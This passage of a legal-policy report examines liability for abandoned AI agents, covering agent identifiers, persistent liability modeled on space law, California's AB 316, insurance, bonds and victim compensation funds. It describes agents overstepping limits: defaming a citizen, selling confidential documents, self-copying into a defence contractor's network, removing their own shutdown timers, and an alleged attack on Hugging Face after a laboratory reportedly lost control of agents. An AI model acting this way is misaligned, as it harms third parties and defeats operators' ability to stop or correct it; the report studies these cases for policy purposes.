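Ball considers tying the identifier to the model instead of the individual agent. If enough agents running one model committed crimes, businesses could blacklist every self-supporting agent that used it. An agent could not escape the blacklist by discarding its own identifier, and AI systems that help to build later models would have a reason to make them behave well. Ball treats a threshold of one crime as a thought experiment and expects a workable one to be much higher, but the rule would still punish lawful agents for other agents' crimes. A criminal might also disguise the model, since operators can modify open-weight models and outsiders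 often cannot tell which model is running.

Borrowed names are harder to prevent because the identifier may have no technical flaw. An operator could pay someone $200 to register an agent, or register it to a company with no assets. The chain of signatures would be valid and lead to a real person or company, but not to the one in charge. Banks have the same problem with people who open accounts for others, and decades of identity checks have not eliminated it. A required bond would at least ensure that some money was available to pay claims.

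### Anonymous speech and anonymous computing

Anonymity protects people who have good reason to hide, including whistleblowers and victims of stalking. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could discourage people from whistleblowing and expressing new ideas, and could expose them to harassment if their details became public. A central database would also attract thieves. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

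Ball proposes separating anonymous speech from anonymous access to dangerous resources. People should be able to keep anonymous social media accounts, perhaps with proof that a human created them, but without revealing which human. They should probably not be able to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously. Businesses that deal with an agent should be able to see whose it is.

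This distinction works well for computing. A company that rents a thousand processors has little need for secrecy from its host, which already collects its payment details. A rule that applied only above a certain size would leave students and hobbyists alone, but it would also miss many of the agents that matter here, because an agent that writes and publishes articles needs very little computing. MJ Rathbun, whose writing harmed Shambaugh, apparently ran on a modest rented server.

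Articles published by agents are therefore the difficult case. If people may speak anonymously through agents, some will use them to defame others on a scale no individual could manage. But requiring every agent that publishes to show its owner's name would also take anonymity away from a dissident who uses one to translate and distribute leaflets. The aim of identifying software can easily merge with that of identifying people, as in Vietnam's draft, whose stated purposes also include eliminating anonymous SIM cards and fake accounts.

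A better compromise is for the agent to show a pseudonymous identifier while an independent intermediary holds the operator's name. The public would know that somebody had registered the agent, and a victim with good evidence could ask for the name. Chan and colleagues suggest such an intermediary, comparing it to internet providers, which give customer details to criminal investigators, but they do not specify who could request a name or on what grounds. Those rules would determine how much anonymity remained. Requiring a court order would protect critics far better than the intermediary's promise to use its judgment, if the courts were independent.

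Public trust may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Ball doubts that Americans would accept a federal identification scheme and thinks a start-up or non-profit might be better placed to build a scheme, with some government involvement. Estonia has an advantage because its residents already use a common identity system every day.

### The three test cases with and without identifiers

Every timber order carries the dissolved furniture company's name, so its suppliers can tell whose agent placed the order without an agent identifier. An identifier would help them earlier, by warning them to stop delivering. If the agent's credential lasted 30 days and only a director could renew it, the orders would become invalid within a month instead of continuing for eight. If the companies register notified the agent register of dissolutions, suppliers that checked each order could stop the same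 day.

The private citizen whom an anonymous agent accuses of fraud is in much the same position as Shambaugh. If the agent has no identifier, the citizen's best chance of finding its operator is to ask the website's host and any platforms involved to preserve their records at once, then seek a court order for the operator's name. If the agent used a platform that required registration, that platform could supply the name. If it published on a server abroad under a stolen identity, a register would probably not help identify the operator. Even a correct name would not show whether the operator was directing the agent or had forgotten it, though a recent manual renewal would be good evidence that someone was still in charge.

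The programmer who destroyed the keys to the translation-selling agent is already easy to find, so identity is not in dispute. If the programmer had to renew the agent's credential, it would have expired before the agent began selling confidential documents a year later, which would have warned customers who checked. If the agent could renew the credential itself, they would have had no such warning. AULA's rules would keep the programmer or another person on record as tied to the agent. Under Ball's proposal, the agent might qualify for its own identifier. Customers would then know which agent had sold their documents, but the register would list no human user.

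## Liability that lasts after the operator leaves

Even when the operator of a harmful agent is found, that person may not have to pay for the harm. Courts usually ask what a defendant did wrong and whether that wrong caused the loss, so an operator who left a year ago may try to blame everything since then on the agent. Existing law handles this argument better than many people expect, but it leaves gaps. A stricter rule, modeled on space law, would make whoever releases an agent liable for any harm it causes for as long as it runs.

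### Negligence, agency and product liability

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the harm. An operator may be careless in releasing an agent without proper limits, or later in failing to stop it. An operator who was careless at release can still be liable after leaving, just as a builder who installs a beam badly is still liable if it falls after the job is finished. It is harder to prove that an operator was careless in failing to stop the agent if they no longer had the means to stop it.

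The duty of care is a bigger obstacle. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that people who deploy AI agents have no overarching duty of care. A doctor who uses an agent owes a duty to patients, and everyone must take reasonable care where there is a risk of physical harm. But negligence law sometimes limits claims for purely financial loss, the kind an abandoned agent is most likely to cause.

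A second route is to treat the operator as a principal, such as an employer or client, and the software as the agent representing them. Kolt summarizes the rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. A principal is liable for wrongs an agent commits within its authority or that the principal later approves, and for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. These rules were written for human agents, and Kolt uses them only as an analogy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also treats agency law as a guide to likely problems and rejects applying it directly to software.

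Courts can reach a similar result without agency law. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But Air Canada was still running the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to consider an operator who had left.

Product liability claims target the developer. In the United States, according to Herbosch, the claimant must show that the developer sold a product, that it was defective and that it caused damage in its unaltered state. An agent that runs on the developer's servers may count as a service rather than a product. A model downloaded for free was not sold, and an agent whose code the operator has rewritten is not unaltered. Courts also tend to treat an AI system's mistakes as design defects, so they ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available. A victim of an abandoned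 agent could argue that a design with an automatic expiry date was a reasonable alternative.

### California's AB 316 and the suit against OpenAI

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* still treated "the AI did it" as an open question in summer 2026.

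The bill is narrow, though its author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office. Its text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, preserves defences based on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. An operator who has left cannot argue that the agent acted alone, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do a year later. The statute also does not mention hosts, and a company that only rents out a server may not have "used" the AI.

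AB 316 creates no new duty either, so the victim still needs a legal basis for the claim. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites the state's general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Renouncing an agent would not excuse an operator's earlier careless management of it, even if the agent were no longer their property.

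California's suit against OpenAI will test how far foreseeability extends when the operator is known. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised the alarm.

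California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

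A ruling that this kind of attack was foreseeable would help later victims of other agents, including abandoned agents. But the case will not settle what happens when an operator has left.

### The European directives and their time limits

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes their producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as a system learns after its release. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

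A victim has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Suppose a company sells the bird newsletter's software in January 2027 and never substantially modifies it. The teacher's death in 2030 would not affect the company's liability, which would normally end in January 2037 even if the agent were still running.

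The directive is therefore the closest thing in current law to liability that attaches at release, although it binds the producer rather than the operator. It also covers only harm to individuals, and only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. The timber suppliers could not use it. The customers whose documents the translation agent sold usually could not either, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt data.

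A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence by shifting part of the burden of proof on causation. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Each country's own law therefore still determines the liability of an operator who was careless and then left.

### After a death or a dissolution

When the person responsible for harm dies, the victim can generally still sue the estate, which pays out of whatever the dead person left. Since 1934, English law has allowed this even if a careless act causes damage only after the death of the person who committed it. A victim could therefore claim for harm done by an agent that the operator released carelessly before dying. The rule does not help the victim if the operator took reasonable care while alive, because a dead person cannot be negligent.

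The estate may also be gone before the harm occurs. Executors pay the debts they know about and distribute the rest, and a self-funding agent could first cause harm years later.

Many American corporations are registered in Delaware. Under section 278 of the state's General Corporation Law, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years so that it can sue, be sued and settle its affairs. A court can extend the period, and a lawsuit that begins in time can continue until it is resolved. Three years would cover the eight months left on the furniture company's server rental, but not the full run of a self-funding agent with enough savings to operate for five years.

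Section 278 also does not allow the corporation to carry on its old business, but the ordering agent is doing so. A liquidator could therefore dispute whether orders placed after the dissolution bind the corporation.

### Whether giving up control pays

Kolt warns that careless use of agency law could reward operators for losing control of their agents. A principal's liability depends partly on how much control the principal has, so the more independent the agent, the weaker the claim against its operator. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who calls this a dangerous perverse incentive. Leibo and colleagues see a similar imbalance, in which owners keep the benefits of an AI system but avoid paying for its harm by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw its decisions.

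Herbosch is more confident in existing law and rejects the argument, made by many scholars, that AI is too unpredictable for negligence law. Herbosch argues that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. The operator of a trading agent could therefore be negligent without being able to predict which trade would go wrong. Blycha and colleagues agree, and add that deployers ought to know about such harm because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions.

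Herbosch also does not think that uncertainty about what caused the harm defeats most claims. American civil courts need only find that something is more likely true than not, and they already handle medical cases in which nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. A later person's carelessness does not necessarily excuse an earlier person's. Under the theory of "enabling torts", someone can be liable for negligently making another person's negligence possible.

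The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kolt criticises a rule based on control while Herbosch defends one based on care. Under Herbosch's rule, discarding the controls can itself be careless. Herbosch has the better argument on this point, and the programmer who destroyed the translation agent's keys should not expect a court to accept that as an excuse.

Herbosch's examples, however, are a doctor, a driver and a lawyer's client, all of whom are still present when the AI makes its mistake. Ordinary law works less well once the operator has gone, because an operator who was careful at release and then died or lost touch with the agent may have done nothing careless that a victim could sue over. Herbosch also concedes that current law leaves some victims to bear the loss, and would prefer developers to be strictly liable in most cases.

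### The argument for liability from release

Persistent liability is liability that continues after the operator stops supervising, transfers or renounces the agent. The argument for it, on the model of the launching state, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person who releases an agent can best foresee that it may be abandoned, and can build in an end.
2. Victims can do neither.
3. Liability that ends when the operator leaves rewards leaving.
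4. Liability should therefore attach at release and stay.

The claim about foresight is largely right, because every operator knows that people die, companies close and interest fades. Operators can plan for this with something as simple as a timer that stops the agent unless a person confirms each month that it should continue.

American courts often judge whether a precaution was required by the Learned Hand formula, which Herbosch applies to AI agents. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

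B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose monthly confirmation costs the teacher $30 a year in time. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the newsletter is abandoned, a 10 per cent chance that it then harms someone and an average loss of $50,000, the expected loss is $100. Leaving out the timer is negligent. If the average loss is only $5,000, the expected loss is $10, and the law of negligence does not require a timer. Under persistent liability without fault, the teacher's estate would pay in both cases.

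But the person who releases an agent is not always the best person to build in a timer that stops it. The teacher bought the newsletter program and may not know how to add one, while its developer could include one in every copy. An agent that can change its own code might also remove the timer. Fagan considers another way to lose control, in which an agent sets up a company that then acts on its own. Fagan accepts that the person who launched the agent might be unable to foresee or prevent this, but notes that a court could still hold that person strictly liable. These objections are a better reason to make developers share the liability than to free the operator from it.

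Whether victims can protect themselves depends on how they meet the agent. The citizen falsely accused of fraud never chose to deal with one and could not have prevented the harm, whereas the timber suppliers gave credit to a customer they could have checked. Herbosch notes that negligence rules are useful when victims should be careful too, and a court could apply this idea by reducing the compensation of a supplier who ignored obvious warnings. The premise therefore holds for strangers but only partly for customers and trading partners.

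Suppose an agent is expected to do $1,000 of damage over the next year, and shutting it down properly would cost its operator $200. If liability ends when the operator leaves, a selfish operator walks away and pays nothing. If liability continues, leaving has an expected cost of $1,000, so the operator shuts the agent down. But if victims can identify only one operator in ten, the expected cost of leaving falls to $100, and leaving is cheaper again. Persistent liability therefore requires a reliable way to find operators, and it gives dishonest ones another reason to hide.

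For operators who die or forget about their agents, the rule has to influence their earlier decision about whether to set a timer or name a deputy.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) raises a different objection, that full liability would lead creators or operators to keep tight control of their agents and limit what the agents could do. For the problem of abandonment, tighter control is mostly a benefit. It would be a drawback if it stopped people from running useful agents that pose little danger. The paper recommends moving gradually towards insurance and deposits.

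The three premises, if true, show that an operator's departure alone should not end liability. They do not prove that liability should last forever or apply without fault. English law already takes this approach to animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, someone who loses or gives up an animal remains its "keeper" until another person becomes one. Hu and Fangting compare abandoned agents to feral animals, whose harm is nobody's responsibility, but the Act is stricter about a recent owner.

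*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes adapting that Act to AI agents, so that a user who knew of the danger and lost control would be strictly liable for later harm. It recognises that an agent may misbehave so rarely that its user has no reason to think it dangerous. A newsletter agent, unlike a tiger, may look harmless for years. A rule that depended on knowledge would therefore miss many of the cases that persistent liability is meant to cover.

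### Where agents differ from satellites

A satellite launch is expensive, rare and visible to other governments, and a state can refuse to license it, whereas anyone with a laptop can release an agent in minutes without leaving a public record. The law would also have to define release, since an agent may run privately for months before it can affect anyone. A workable definition is the moment when someone starts an agent with a goal and lets it act on outside systems.

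A second difference is that an agent can easily copy itself. An operator would answer for those copies, as a launching state does for its satellite's fragments, so that copying doesn't end the operator's liability. But a satellite can break into only so many pieces, while an agent could keep copying itself with no fixed limit, and its operator's liability could grow just as far. Someone who steals the program and starts it with a new goal has released a new agent.

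People also modify agents much more often than satellites. If liability stayed with the launcher even after a hijacking, as it does in space, the teacher would have to pay if a criminal rewrote the newsletter program to steal passwords. A fairer rule would treat anyone who substantially changes an agent as releasing it again, and would keep the original operator liable only for carelessness that let the criminal in. Changes that an agent makes to itself should not relieve anyone of liability.

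Many people can contribute to one harmful act. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies. Three months later, federal agents report that the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network, and some of the AI agents no longer exist. A rule that made whoever launched an agent strictly liable would blame the user, who started the process by tapping "Yes" and probably understood it least. Arbel and colleagues would hold human owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

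The most serious difference is that launching states are permanent and can usually pay, while an operator may be a person who dies or a company that dissolves. Lasting liability is worth much less against such operators, because the claim may remain valid when there is no money to pay it.

### Who should count as the launcher

An agent, like a satellite, could have several launchers.

| Possible launcher | Reasons to choose it | Main difficulty |
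|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chooses the goal, takes the benefit and can normally stop the agent | May be dead, poor or hidden |
| Developer | Can build an end into every copy and often has money | Did not choose the goal and may not know that the agent exists |
| Host | Can switch off the agent and has the customer's details | Usually cannot see what the agent is doing |
| State | Does not die and can pay | Has no launch to license, so taxpayers would cover private risks it never approved |

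Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources for repairing it. Relevant evidence would include access to safety tests, power to change the agent's design, and technical and financial means. This avoids rewarding operators for giving up control, because their liability depends on what they could have done earlier. But used alone, this approach too readily assigns liability to the richest party. A large AI company could have to pay for a fraud that a customer planned and concealed from it.

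The operator is the best primary launcher because it decides to let the agent act in the world. Developers should share liability when they sell an agent with no working way to shut it down. A host is less connected to the harm, so it would be reasonable to make it liable only if it keeps an agent running after receiving good evidence that the agent is abandoned and dangerous. Making the state a launcher would protect victims best, but a government that cannot see or license releases could do little to prevent the harm it would pay for.

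The choice between absolute and fault liability could follow the division in space law. A stranger harmed by an abandoned agent is like a person on the ground, who does not have to prove fault. Two companies whose trading agents damage each other's business are more like states whose satellites collide. Both accepted the risk, so it makes sense to require the one that sues to prove fault.

Unlike negligence law, absolute liability would cover a careful operator who dies. It would also make more people pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for deployers an open question and warn that it would discourage people from using agents unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Herbosch would generally place strict liability on developers and keep deployers under negligence law. This approach works well for a commercial product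 with an identifiable maker, but poorly for an agent that its operator assembled from free software.

### Open-weight developers, heirs and buyers

A company that releases an open-weight model cannot recall it or see who is using it. If releasing the model counted as launching every agent later built on it, the company would carry an unlimited risk for decades. The company is more like a supplier of rocket parts, since a model does nothing until somebody gives it a goal and a computer. The new EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a business that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the result. A developer could still be negligent if it knew that a model was good at spreading across other people's devices and released it without reasonable precautions.

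An heir should not inherit unlimited liability for an agent they did not know existed. The dead operator's estate can pay for harm the agent causes, up to the estate's value. Once the heir knows about the agent and has the passwords, continuing to run it or collect its subscription payments is the heir's own choice. But if accessing the account were enough to make an heir liable, a cautious heir would leave the agent running. A short period in which heirs could shut down an agent without taking on liability would avoid this problem.

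When an agent is sold, the buyer should become liable on taking control, even though a satellite buyer's state does not. But if the seller were released at once, an operator could escape liability by selling a dangerous agent for $1 to a company with no assets. The seller could remain liable until an identified buyer had taken over and shown that it could pay damages, for example by having insurance. A seller who hid a known defect would stay liable for it even after that.

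### Applying the rules to the three test cases

Persistent liability does little to help the furniture company's suppliers. They know who the operator was, and if it were registered in Delaware they could sue it for three years after dissolution, but it has no money and its directors are not normally liable for its debts. A duty to switch off agents before dissolution, with a personal penalty for directors who ignored it, would have been more useful, because someone was still in charge of the company at that point.

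The private citizen accused of fraud cannot use any liability rule until someone identifies the operator. Both California and England normally allow only one year to sue for defamation, and in England the claim also ends if the operator dies. Absolute liability would face a constitutional barrier in the United States, where the Supreme Court has not allowed liability without fault for defamation on matters of public concern. Persistent liability would still help against a living operator whose excuse was that they had forgotten the agent, if the citizen could show that releasing it without supervision or an end date was careless.

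Persistent liability makes the most difference in the case of the translation agent. In California, AB 316 would prevent the programmer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the programmer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the sale of confidential documents a year later. The customers would reply that misuse of documents is an obvious kind of harm for an agent that handles them, and that destroying the only keys made the agent impossible to stop. They would have a good chance of proving negligence, although a court might limit their claim if the loss was purely financial. Under persistent absolute liability, they would need to prove only that the programmer released the agent and that it caused their loss.

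## Paying victims when no responsible person can be found

Many operators of abandoned agents will be what lawyers call "judgment-proof", meaning they have too little money to pay for the harm they did. Other operators will be impossible to find. In both cases, the victim's compensation has to come from somewhere else, such as an insurer, a deposit the operator left behind, or other people who run agents.

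### Why liability fails against a poor or missing operator

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because nobody can lose more than they have. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of doing $500,000 of harm, which is an expected harm of $10,000 a year. If the operator has only $50,000 in assets, they expect to lose 2 per cent of that, or $1,000 a year, and victims bear the other $9,000. If the operator gains $4,000 a year from the agent, they will keep running it, although it does more harm than good on average.

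The operator will also take too little care. Suppose monitoring costs $800 a year and halves the chance of harm. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but under absolute liability it saves the operator only $500, so a selfish operator won't buy it. Under a negligence rule, the same monitoring frees the operator from liability and saves the full $1,000, so it is worth buying. Shavell proves more generally that people begin taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under absolute liability. This counts against persistent absolute liability as a way to make poor operators careful, but under negligence the victims of a careful operator receive nothing.

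An operator who hides can also leave victims unpaid, even if the operator could afford to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing" defendant from the judgment-proof one, whereas earlier writers used the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because the two problems need different solutions. An agent identifier may help victims find a rich operator who is hiding, but it doesn't help them collect from an operator who has no money.

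### Compulsory insurance

An operator with $50,000 has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the agent in the example would cost at least $10,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the operator would not otherwise bear. The law would therefore have to require insurance, as it does for cars. Operators would pay the premiums and pass on what they could to customers, and those who gained only $4,000 a year from such an agent would switch it off.

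Insurance also makes operators more careful only if the insurer can tell how careful they are. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who might do $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover, the same cut lowers the premium by $500 if the insurer can observe the extra care. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same and the person has less reason to be careful than without insurance.

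An insurer could easily test whether an agent has a working shutdown timer, but would find it much harder to check whether the operator reads what the agent sends. Compulsory insurance is therefore likely to encourage shutdown devices more than good supervision. For abandoned agents, this is the better priority, because a shutdown device can work when no one is supervising the agent.

An insurance rule also needs somebody to turn uninsured agents away. Police can look up a car's number plate and seize the car if it is uninsured. For an unregistered agent, the nearest equivalents to the police are hosting and payment companies, which could demand proof of insurance before opening an account. An agent running on its operator's own computer, or on other people's hijacked devices, might never face such a check.

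### What insurers would cover in 2026

The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that insurers have not yet settled how to price and underwrite the risk from agents, because agents do not behave the same way each time and leave thin records of what they did. Claims involving one agent can also fall under several kinds of policy. If the agent leaks its passwords, the claim falls under cyber insurance, but if it misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, the claim falls under professional liability.

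Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower clause excludes only that last category. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy. A small firm's ordinary policy may therefore not pay if its agent publishes a false accusation.

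Specialist insurance exists for losses caused by faulty AI tools, such as the policy that the start-up Armilla launched in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. But an ordinary policy covers a fixed period and ends unless the customer renews it, so it is likely to lapse soon after an operator dies or forgets the agent.

Because these policies are hard to price, there is good reason to start with low limits. If a policy pays at most $100,000, the insurer knows the most it can lose on that policy, even if it can only guess how likely the loss is. Victims whose losses exceed the limit would recover only part of them. Low limits protect insurers less well against a flaw shared by many agents, since thousands of agents using one model could go wrong in the same week and all their victims could claim at once.

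### The Nairobi Convention on shipwrecks

Shipping has the same problem of vanishing owners. A sunken ship is usually worth less than it costs to remove, and its owner may be a company with no other assets. IMO, the UN's shipping agency, cites an estimate of almost 1,300 abandoned wrecks worldwide. The *Nairobi International Convention on the Removal of Wrecks, 2007*, which took effect in April 2015, ensures that someone other than the owner can pay. The Dutch government lists 78 states as parties, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, under whose flags much of the world's merchant fleet sails.

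Article 10 makes the registered owner liable for the cost of locating, marking and removing a dangerous wreck. The coastal state does not have to prove fault, and the exceptions are narrow, such as an act of war. Article 12 requires insurance or a similar guarantee for every ship of 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more. Member states must keep uninsured ships from sailing under their flags. They must also ensure that foreign ships using their ports have cover, so an owner cannot escape the rule just by registering in a country outside the Convention.

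If the owner misses the removal deadline or cannot be contacted, the coastal state may remove the wreck and claim directly from the insurer. The insurer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the owner is bankrupt or has been wound up. Suppose removal costs $8 million, the ship's insurance limit is $6 million and the owner has dissolved. The state recovers $6 million from the insurer and pays the remaining $2 million. The state must sue within three years of deciding that the wreck is a hazard, and no later than six years after the accident.

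Two of these rules would suit abandoned agents well. One would let victims of a dissolved company claim directly from its insurer. The Convention also requires at least three months' notice to the authorities before insurance can end early. Similar notice to an agent's host would give the host time to stop the agent before the cover ended.

The insurer can refuse to pay if it shows that the owner's wilful misconduct caused the accident, a rule that would suit agents badly. An insurer might use it against customers of the translation-selling agent, whose programmer deliberately destroyed the keys, and they would lose their cover because the operator had behaved especially badly. A scheme for agents should make the insurer pay and let it recover the money from the operator.

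The Convention also covers only the cost of making a wreck safe, so people injured in the accident have to claim under other rules. It works because large ships need ports, where officials can inspect their papers, whereas an agent can move to another host in minutes.

### Bonds and money staked by the agent

A bond is a sum that the operator deposits with a third party before releasing an agent and gets back once the agent has shut down. Unlike savings in the operator's own account, it remains available to victims if the operator dies, flees or is dissolved. It can work for an anonymous operator because a victim only needs to link the harm to the agent and its deposit. For an unregistered agent, the host would have to collect the bond when it rented out the server, and victims would need a way to learn that the bond existed.

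At 5 per cent interest, a $50,000 bond costs the operator $2,500 a year in lost income. The more serious objection is that many people do not have $50,000, and Shavell shows how requiring assets can exclude people who should take part. Suppose an activity has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of harm, whatever precautions people take. Some people would gain $5,000 from it and others $15,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so only those who would gain $15,000 should take part.

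A requirement to have slightly more than $50,000 deters the first group, because each of them then has more than $5,000 to lose on average. But it also bars everyone in the second group who has less. Compulsory insurance at a fair price costs $10,000, which deters the first group and admits anyone in the second who can afford the premium. Small developers therefore have a good argument for being allowed to buy insurance instead of posting a large bond, but not for releasing agents with no security.

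Bonds have one advantage over insurance, which is that the operators' own money stays at risk. Shavell finds that requiring assets can therefore work better when insurers cannot observe how careful operators are. It would make sense to let the retired teacher buy cheap insurance for the bird newsletter, but to require a substantial bond from someone who releases an agent with no means of stopping it.

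A self-funding agent could put up the money itself. *The Agent Economy* notes that agents begin with no assets to pledge, and proposes that they instead stake their reputation, measured by a public score based on past work. An agent that defaulted would have its score lowered and lose business. This might discourage bad work, but it would not compensate the victim. Agents in this proposal also issue their own identities, so one with a ruined score might start again under a new name.

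Money would be better security, but someone has to set it aside in advance. Qu and colleagues explain that a blockchain's rules provide no way to disable a wallet, so a court may be unable to freeze one whose keys nobody has. They describe a design in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and pays part of any surplus above a set level into a second wallet shared with its developer. The same arrangement could fund a reserve for victims. But at $10 a day, the reserve would hold only $3,650 after a year, and an agent can do serious harm on its first day. The agent's customers would pay for the reserve through higher prices.

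Someone would also have to judge the claims. The blockchain programs in *The Agent Economy* release payment automatically when they receive cryptographic proof that an agent has finished a computation. Such proof cannot show that a document was confidential or that an accusation was false, so a reserve for those harms would need a human arbitrator with the power to approve claims and pay them.

### When the culprit is one of several

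Sometimes a victim can only narrow the search to a few possible culprits. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The state's supreme court made both hunters liable unless one could prove he had not fired the shot.

The rule applies only when there are few suspects and all of them were at fault, so it is of little use if the agent's operator left no trace. It could apply if records traced an attack to one of two agents that shared an internet address, and both operators had been careless. It would not apply if the attacker could be any of 10,000 people who had installed the same free software, since nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong.

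In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not show which of them had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each of which would pay according to its share. The court later ruled that no company owes more than its own share, so if the companies in court had 60 per cent of the market, a victim with $100,000 of losses would receive $60,000.

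This rule suits space debris well. A state whose broken rocket supplied 60 per cent of the fragments in an orbit would pay 60 per cent of every loss there. The rule suits AI agents less well because AI models differ in their safeguards, whereas all the companies made DES to the same formula, so market share was a reasonable measure of the danger each had created. A careful AI developer with many customers would pay more than a careless one with few. Victims would also have to show that supplying the model was wrongful.

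### A fund for victims of untraced drivers

British law has a more general answer for people injured by unknown drivers. *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement*, a paper by the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), explains that a victim who cannot trace anyone responsible has no ordinary claim for damages. The MIB, which every insurer selling British motor policies must fund, pays such victims instead. It did so voluntarily for some years before signing a formal agreement with the government in 1969.

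The current rules apply to accidents since March 2017. According to MIB (2017), the bureau investigates each claim at its own expense and asks whether the unknown driver would probably have been liable. If so, it pays what a court would have awarded, less a deduction if the victim was partly to blame. It does not pay people who could recover the money elsewhere, such as from their own insurance. It pays for damaged property only if someone in the same accident died or needed substantial hospital treatment, and the owner pays the first £400.

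In 2024 the bureau received 14,712 new hit-and-run claims and 8,206 involving uninsured drivers, according to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. It settled the claims of more than 34,000 victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers for over £400 million, or roughly £12,000 each. By the end of the year, settling a claim took 271 days. The bureau charged insurers £506.6 million, which they can pass on to their customers.

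So careful drivers subsidise careless ones. The levy comes to about £12 for each of the 42 million policies in the bureau's database. That is a small price for sparing a few people a ruinous loss, but it does nothing to make the drivers at fault drive better. The bureau recovered only £17.8 million in 2024 from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts.

A fund for victims of untraceable agents could work in much the same way, without requiring agents to be registered. Since agents have no compulsory insurance, the levy would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from hosts and companies that sell access to models. They could pay more if their customers' agents caused more claims, which would reduce the subsidy and give them a reason to screen customers. But this levy would be easier to avoid than the British levy on motorists. If it were high, some operators would move to hosts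 abroad or use open-weight models at home and contribute nothing.

Fault would also be harder to prove. Skid marks and witnesses can show that an unknown driver was speeding, but the evidence that an unknown operator was careless is usually in the records nobody can find. The fund would do better to ask only whether an agent caused the harm and whether the victim made a proper effort to trace its operator.

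Paying victims when no responsible person can be found would make fraud easier, because anyone could release an agent anonymously, have it attack them and claim compensation. The bureau's rule on damaged property helps to keep out people who invent a hit-and-run to repair a scratched car. A similar rule would exclude nearly every victim of an abandoned agent, since most of them lose money or reputation without being physically injured. A fund for agents would have to rely on low limits on payments and careful investigation instead.

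Such a fund should help people like the private citizen falsely accused of fraud, though a ruined reputation is harder to value than a broken leg. The timber suppliers have a much weaker case, since they could have insured against a customer's failure to pay.

### The European Parliament's 2017 proposal

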